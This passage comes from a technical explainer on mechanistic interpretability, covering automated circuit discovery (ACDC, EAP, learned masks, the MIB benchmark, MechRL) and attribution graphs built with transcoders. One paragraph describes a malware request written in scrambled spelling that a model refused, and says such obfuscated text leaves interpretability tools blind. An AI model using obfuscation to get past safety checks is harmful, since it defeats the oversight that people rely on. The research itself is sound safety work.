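The circuit {A, B} answers all four prompts, so it is perfectly faithful. It is also minimal, because removing either unit loses two prompts. But it isn't complete, because removing both A and B leaves the circuit empty, while the full model still answers every prompt through X, Y and Z. All six units are faithful and complete but not minimal, because W never does anything. The five units other than W pass all three tests, although two of them are enough to do the task.

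Wang and colleagues' circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which makes it 87% faithful. A simpler version without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score was at least as faithful, with a gap of 0.1, but it failed the completeness test on randomly chosen subsets. The full circuit passed on random subsets and on whole classes of heads, but failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subset, where the gap reached 3.09. Checking every subset of the circuit's 26 heads would have taken about 67 million comparisons.

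### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher supplies the graph, prompts that show the behaviour, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it replaces one incoming edge's activation with the corrupted value and measures how far the model's predictions have moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If $H$ is what remains of the graph, ACDC permanently deletes the edge from $w$ to $v$ when

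$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

One of the test behaviours was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC never restores a deleted edge, so its result can depend on the order of the tests. In the six-unit model, if it tests A first, it deletes A because X and Y cover the same prompts, then deletes B because X and Z cover B's prompts, and ends with {X, Y, Z}. If it tests X, Y and Z first, it ends with {A, B}. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same sensitivity in GPT-2 small by changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. On the Mary task, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least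 one.

ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues recovered the heads that lower the right name's score only when they used KL divergence with a very small threshold. ACDC's success could also depend on the replacement value. On two tiny transformers with known circuits, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

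The search takes roughly one model run for every edge tested. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour on GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used about 736 GPU-hours for 75 ACDC circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, or about ten GPU-hours per circuit.

### Scoring every edge at once

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP uses attribution to estimate the effect of corrupting each edge, sorts the edges by the size of the estimate, and keeps the top $k$. It needs the same prompt pairs as ACDC, along with a metric that has a useful gradient. KL divergence doesn't work, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there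 is zero for every edge.

EAP can also miss redundant units. In the six-unit model, two units can handle each prompt, so a small change to any one unit has no effect, and EAP would score all six at zero.

A circuit can also contain nearly all the right parts and still fail because one connection is missing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP missed the crucial edge from the input to the first MLP.

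The remedy proposed there is EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients by moving the input from its corrupted version to its clean one, usually in five steps. A variant moves each layer's activations instead of the input, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, that means about 130 passes instead of five.

EAP-IG still scores each edge separately, so the $k$ highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working path. In models with more than 160 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy when cut to the same size as ACDC's, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

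### Learning a mask

Another approach tests the edges together. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its normal activation and a corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to keep the output close to the original, with a penalty for every edge left on. The researcher then rounds each number to 0 or 1. The inputs are the prompt pairs, a loss and the weight of the penalty.

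Because the mask is trained on sets of edges, it can in principle keep one of two redundant routes where EAP would discard both, but training it takes far more memory. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes running a version of the method on a 13-billion-parameter model using 32 H100 GPUs. The circuits it found in large models could still have hundreds of edges that someone would have to interpret.

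Optimisation can also return a circuit when the network has not learned one. Conmy and colleagues tested an older masking method on networks whose trained weights they had reset, and it still improved its score, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. The method had found a subset of edges that happened to give the right output, rather than a mechanism the network had learned.

### Circuits made of features

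The heads and MLPs in these circuits each do many things, so even a correct circuit may explain little. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses SAE features as the nodes instead, which requires a trained SAE for every part of the model the circuit covers. The method scores the features using attribution with integrated gradients and includes those above a threshold in the circuit.

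Finer nodes make a circuit more useful. Marks and colleagues improved a classifier by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to its task, which would be hard to do with whole attention heads. They also produced thousands of circuits for behaviours identified by an automated process. But every fault in the dictionary carries over to the circuit. Absorption, for example, would leave a gap wherever the general feature fails to activate.

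### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models, prompts and corrupted partners. The tasks are the Mary sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. With $m$ as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything ablated, they define faithfulness as

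$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. Each method produces circuits $C_k$ containing a proportion $k$ of the edges, and the benchmark averages over sizes in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD measures how much a circuit's behaviour differs from the model's, so lower is better. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one, and guessing would score 0.5.

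| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Mary, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Mary, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Hard ARC, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
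| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Whole nodes, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs does best on average over both measures. The poor results for exact patching are surprising, since attribution patching only approximates it. Exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples for it. It also tests each edge separately, and the sum of the separate effects may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once. They did not include ACDC in the comparison.

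These scores depend little on how well a method does on small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. The integral gives equal weight to every percentage point of size, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges make up a twentieth of it. At the sizes the benchmark samples, a method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more would have a CMD of about 0.034. That is close to EAP-IG's score on GPT-2 small, where 2% is about 640 edges. EAP-IG's good scores on MIB are therefore consistent with its failure in Makou and colleagues' comparison, where most of the circuits had under 10% of the edges.

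A follow-up competition improved the scores but produced no winner. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution and a learned mask, and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the Mary task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. A CPR so far above 1 means the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the model does, so they do the task well but describe the model poorly. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. Its method matched or beat the earlier CMD scores on several tasks, but its score of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B was worse than the 0.09 from plain EAP.

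Faithfulness is an unreliable guide to which circuit is right. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, against a reference. When the experimenters replaced activations with corrupted ones, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence in 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. When they replaced activations with their averages, the figure for EAP-IG rose to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

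The way a circuit is scored can also make it look more accurate than it is. Many researchers score a circuit with all the outgoing edges of its nodes, including edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Another common check is to run the model without the circuit and confirm that the behaviour disappears. *Query Circuits* (2025) shows that the behaviour disappears whichever method found the circuit, so passing the check isn't evidence that one method is better than another.

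### Training an agent to search

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka trained a reinforcement-learning agent, MechRL, to prune circuits in GPT-2 small, so that training on some behaviours would help it find circuits for others. The agent begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge that leaves a single component, or stop. One run of the model then measures the faithfulness of the remaining circuit, defined here as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge cut.

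The reward for a step is the change in

$$\Phi(f, k) = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\; f^* - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $K$ is 3,000, $f$ is the faithfulness and $f^*$ is the target. The $w$ term pays the agent for removing edges. The $\lambda$ term is much larger, and it penalises the agent only when faithfulness falls below the target. Each behaviour has its own target, a little under what all 3,000 edges can achieve. The network that chooses the cuts applies the same weights to every edge, so it can handle behaviours with different candidate edges.

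Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours, four variants each of the Mary task, the war-dates task and completing the documentation of a Python function. He then froze the agent and tested it on seven new behaviours. Its circuit for choosing a named person's pronoun had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997, while its circuit for a simple syllogism had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. A further 80 rounds of training on the syllogism alone cut that circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.920. Agents trained from scratch for 200 rounds usually ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those the pretrained agent found after 80 further rounds, which is the best evidence that some of the skill transfers.

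For behaviours outside the training set, the table shows the agent's results after those extra 80 rounds. The aim was a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: runs | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges | MechRL: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary task (in training) | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| War dates (in training) | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Pronouns | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |
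| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | target not reached | 290 | 2,446 |
| Capital of a country | target not reached | 5,171 | 3,000 | 650 (faithfulness 0.89) | 2,364 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target for eight of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. The exceptions were a task about acronyms, where EAP-IG needed 100 edges and ACDC needed 103, and a task about capitals, where ACDC missed the target. EAP-IG needs no further runs once it has scored the edges, and it did well when the behaviour depended on only a few edges. MechRL performed more consistently across behaviours, but Khadka acknowledges that it neither found the smallest circuits nor used the least compute.

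It is also doubtful that the agent saves runs overall. Training it took about 600,000 runs. ACDC averaged about 8,300 per behaviour and the frozen agent about 2,500, so the agent would have to be used on roughly a hundred behaviours to save as many runs as its training took. The extra 80 rounds take around 40,000 runs each time, more than ACDC's whole search, so anyone who needs them for each new behaviour will always use more runs than with ACDC.

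MechRL does more than repeat EAP-IG's ranking. Choosing the same number of edges by EAP-IG score alone would have left out between 30% and 50% of the edges MechRL kept, and deleting these edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. Khadka also reports that the circuits contained most or all of the components earlier researchers identified by hand. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes and a circuit with several hundred edges could easily include most of them.

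The list of 3,000 candidates is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Khadka left out induction, one of the best-understood behaviours, because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidates. He suggests training another network to predict the effect of a cut, so that the agent could practise on the full graph without running the model for each cut.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

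In the six-unit model, {A, B} and {X, Y, Z} share no units, and each answers every prompt. Chen and colleagues looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small by learning one mask, then a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. On the Mary task they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared 96 edges, 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks and concluded that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ones, not *the* mechanism.

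This is a serious problem for claims that a model does a task in a particular way. But the result depends on what counts as doing the task. A circuit was scored as correct if it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, however small the margin. When Chen and colleagues ran a different masking method with the same kind of narrow goal, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%.

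The circuits may also share a few important edges. Across 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone could do the task with over 90% accuracy. Three of them alone reached 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. When Chen and colleagues excluded them, they could find a good circuit for each order of the names separately, but not for the whole task.

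The attention head in that chain is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's score in the intact model, where it attends mostly to "Mary". Chen and colleagues set every other edge to zero, including those that determine where the head attends, so it probably attends evenly to the whole sentence. It would then lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the three edges solve the task in a way the model normally doesn't, and a circuit's ability to do a task in isolation is poor evidence that the model normally uses it.

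Makou and colleagues instead argue that circuits can look different and still describe the same computation. They used a copying task, in which a sequence of words starts to repeat and the model has to continue it. They drew the words from four bands according to how often they appear in the training data. ACDC found different circuits for rare and common words in five Pythia models. But the circuits also worked on words from other bands, and the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms.

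To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the same procedure told the two apart. They think that when several edges are dispensable, tiny differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps. They recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This is sound for a core that produces most of the behaviour, but it would discard a backup route that only some runs find, making the circuit less complete.

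Alternative circuits may be more common for some prompts than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Why no one can be sure of the smallest circuit

A graph with 32,000 edges has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible circuits, a number with more than 9,600 digits. A clever search might avoid trying them all, but no known algorithm can find the smallest faithful circuit in every large network in a practical amount of time. In the six-unit model, finding that circuit means choosing the fewest units that together cover all the prompts, which is the set cover problem. An algorithm that worked for every network would therefore also solve set cover, which is NP-hard.

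Greedy search doesn't guarantee finding the smallest circuit. When ACDC ends with {X, Y, Z}, removing any one of the three makes the circuit fail on a prompt, so the circuit seems as small as possible. To reach the smaller circuit {A, B}, ACDC would have to restore two units it had already deleted.

Finding the smallest circuit may be easier in trained networks than in the worst case, and a circuit can be useful without being the smallest. ACDC's circuit for the war-dates task has 68 edges, which is few enough to study even if 60 would have been enough. But researchers can't show that a circuit is the smallest, so Mueller and colleagues use circuit size only to compare methods. Several small circuits can also do the same task, so the model might not use the smallest one.

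### What people still have to choose

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps, which are choosing a behaviour with its prompts and metric, choosing the units, and searching for the circuit. ACDC and its successors automate only the search. A researcher still has to find a behaviour that prompts can bring out and write a corrupted version of each prompt. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), making these pairs is the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Its toolkit generates pairs from a user's structured data, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, but the user still has to define a template.

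As in any patching experiment, the corrupted prompt partly determines what the result explains. Mueller and colleagues note that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name in the Mary sentence with a random one, the circuit only has to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to that random name.

A set of prompts can also leave out the cases where the mechanism fails. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, only the wrong name occurs twice, and GPT-2 small gives it a higher probability than the right name only 0.7% of the time. Because they knew that the circuit detects repeated names, they added a sentence that repeated the right name too. In one example, Mary, the right name, has a good day before John hands over the milk. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time. Adding a sentence that repeated the wrong name instead caused no such errors, so the extra length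 was not the cause. No search on the original prompts could have revealed this weakness, because none of them repeated both names.

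## Tracing a single answer with attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) introduced a method for explaining why a model chose a particular token. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. It needs only that prompt, whereas circuit discovery usually takes many prompts, each with a corrupted partner, and often returns whole attention heads and MLPs whose roles researchers still have to work out. The graph describes a more readable copy of the model, so it may be wrong about the original where the two compute differently.

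### Replacing the MLPs with features

An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it. Between an SAE feature in one layer and another in a later layer there are thousands of MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on the other depends on everything else in the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

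$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

An SAE would learn to return $h$ itself. Because a transcoder does the MLP's job, it can take the MLP's place in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $h'_\ell$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads and $y_\ell$ is its output, the feature strengths $a_\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat y_\ell$ are

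$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h'_\ell\big), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\, i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \|w_{\ell,i}\|\, a_{\ell,i}\big)$$

where $w_{\ell,i}$ joins together all the vectors that feature $i$ writes, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a fairly strong one.

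Letting each feature write to many layers makes the graphs simpler, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. Separate transcoders need a new feature at each of those layers, while a CLT can use a single feature.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token, and the CLT's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A CLT with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%.

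Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's gives the replacement model. The 18-layer model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But most published case studies are on Haiku, where the reconstruction error was nearly twice as large.

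### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy for each prompt, because a copy that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide the stream, and hold both fixed in the copy. At every token and layer, they also add an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction.

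This local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the outputs match exactly only because the error terms add back whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so they would match even if the transcoders had learned a useless dictionary.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's direct influence on a later one is linear. The contribution of source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

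$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from the vectors that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The contributions from features, prompt tokens and error terms add up to the target's score before its threshold. One backward pass per target finds them all.

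Even a short prompt can have millions of these links, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute size of each contribution and scales the inputs to every node so that they total 1. If $\bar A$ is the matrix of scaled links, the influence of one node on another over all paths is

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the logit for "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40% from a Texas feature. The "say Austin" feature gets 50% of its input from the Texas feature, 25% from a feature for capitals and 25% from an error term. The Texas feature's total influence on the logit is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. The capitals feature and the error term each have an influence of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically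 leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 links.

The same numbers measure how much of the answer the graph explains. If the Texas and capitals features trace back entirely to words in the prompt, 85% of the influence starts from the prompt and 15% from the error term, so the graph's replacement score is 85%. On a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the 18-layer model's graph scored 61% with a CLT and 37% with per-layer transcoders.

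A person then labels the surviving features by reading text that activates them, and groups those with the same role on this prompt into supernodes. For example, in a made-up acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered every case they needed.

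### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Haiku. In one example, Haiku is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answers "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activated "say Austin" features, which raised the logit for "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that didn't depend on this chain.

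After settling on their labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. Finally, when they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features found in a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

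The swap is the best evidence, because the two-step interpretation predicts one particular new answer. The effects of one feature group on another are less convincing. An intervention adds the same vectors that the graph's links were calculated from, so with attention held fixed, it is almost certain to confirm a direct link. Only effects further along the chain, or on the output, could easily have turned out differently. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To suppress a feature, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, because setting it to zero often changed too little. As with other steering, this can push a feature to values it never has on its own.

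A prediction can also fail in a way that is easy to overlook. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. The last-digit path includes a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. If so, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The interventions support separate paths for size and last digit, but not this explanation of how suppression changes the last digit.

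The graphs were more useful for finding steps that nobody had thought to test. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Steering the planned word had an effect only at the line-break token. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have missed the features.

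These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph worked, an experienced reader could spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting further validation. Anthropic estimated the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

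### Explaining where attention looks

The copy takes its attention patterns from the original, so the graph can trace what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Sometimes the reason is all we want to know. If a text has already mentioned Aunt Sally, Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", which is easy to guess without it. The graph leaves out induction heads, which the field had partly understood since 2021.

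Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. A head's attention score multiplies the stream at the token doing the looking by the stream at the token it might look at. If both streams are sums of features, the score splits into pairs:

$$h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,\,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(\phi_i^\top W_{QK}\, \phi_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

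Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths at the two tokens, and $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the feature directions. Each pair of features shows what the head was matching. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each link in the graph passed through each head.

To do this, they replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. The number of possible chains of attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, whereas a path between SAE features in neighbouring layers can go through only one head. With SAEs, however, the links through the MLPs are no longer linear, a problem that transcoders had solved.

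In the Sally example, the important heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both tokens. When Kamath and colleagues stopped the heads from matching this feature at "Sally", the model began to suggest generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when they kept the other heads' attention fixed. Self-repair was therefore probably part of the reason they had to intervene on so many.

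Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected mechanism behind Haiku's "Yes" when it is asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did so when it didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' input changed the answer to "No". There was no clear evidence that Haiku recalls a banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

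If two tokens each have 100 active features, there are 10,000 feature pairs to rank for each head. A token's score also doesn't fully explain the attention it receives, because the softmax normalizes scores across tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Nobody had automated the search for these suppressive effects, though a person could find them by inspection.

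Other researchers have tried to break attention into simpler parts. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the query-key space into a few low-dimensional, interpretable components. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces whole attention layers with a larger set of sparse heads, much as transcoders replace MLPs. These heads performed noticeably worse when their queries and keys had fewer dimensions, which suggests that attention often depends on several matches at once. Kamath and colleagues observed two such matches when the aunt was called Mary Sue. The heads matched "Mary" with the token after "Mary" and, independently, one aunt's name with another.

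### Errors and inactive features

Error terms have no inputs, so any path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. The CLT had seen little text like that in training, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who attack models often use strange text on purpose. Kamath and colleagues found that features for "correct answer" guided the model's attention in a multiple-choice question, but error terms kept them from finding how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

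Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily fix this. Researchers from five organisations compared transcoder designs in a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Adding a direct linear connection from input to output lowered the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 but generally didn't raise the replacement score. Training GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

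Inactive features are easier to miss because the graph leaves them out. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when it replies as an assistant. Features for a famous person suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would therefore have to show the suppressed features. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works well when someone already suspects what is missing, but it again requires a second prompt.

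### When the copy computes differently

The local replacement model can give the same answer as the original through a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers. Their graphs did better at predicting how ablating one feature would affect the activity of another, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and real effects over 20 prompts. This is accurate enough for choosing which links to test, but a long chain of links still needs testing before it can be trusted.

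A CLT's ability to write to many layers can itself cause errors. For an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven layers of Copenhagen features, while the CLT compressed this path into features in layer 1. The CLT's shorter graph is easier to read, but it hid the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another in the longer graph.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, shows this problem in a small network whose true steps are known. The CLT rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, much as it encourages absorption in SAEs. Suppose a model computes B from A, and then C from B in a later layer. A single CLT feature that detects A can write both B and C, which usually incurs a lower penalty than using a separate feature for each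 step.

In preliminary evidence from real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. This matters for claims like the one about Dallas, which depend on whether an intermediate step exists. A cross-layer transcoder is more likely to miss a real intermediate step than to show a false one, so the Texas features are fairly safe evidence that the model used one. A graph with no intermediate step is much weaker evidence that the model took a shortcut.

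Even an accurate graph explains only one run. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but graphs of addition show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. The joint review suggests that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures into separate features. Someone might have to compare many related prompts to recover the general rule.

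### Going back to neurons

If the CLT causes so many of these problems, researchers could instead build graphs from the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that neurons worked clearly worse than transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a smaller difference than that result suggested. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained one small linear correction to their combined output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less well.

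They also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of 13 open transcoders, these features accounted for about half of all feature activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only neuron features correspond reliably to anything in the original MLP, partly because the others change when the transcoder is trained with a different random seed.

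Their counts support this better for small dictionaries than for large ones. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 78% of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million features, 22,000 had a match, but only 48% of these were neuron features. So large dictionaries contain thousands of features that reappear in a second run and are not neuron features. Transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases that almost no single neuron detected. For graphs, the choice between neurons and transcoders depends on the transcoder. At practical levels of sparsity, neurons had lower replacement scores than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than the TopK transcoders.

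### Larger models and longer texts

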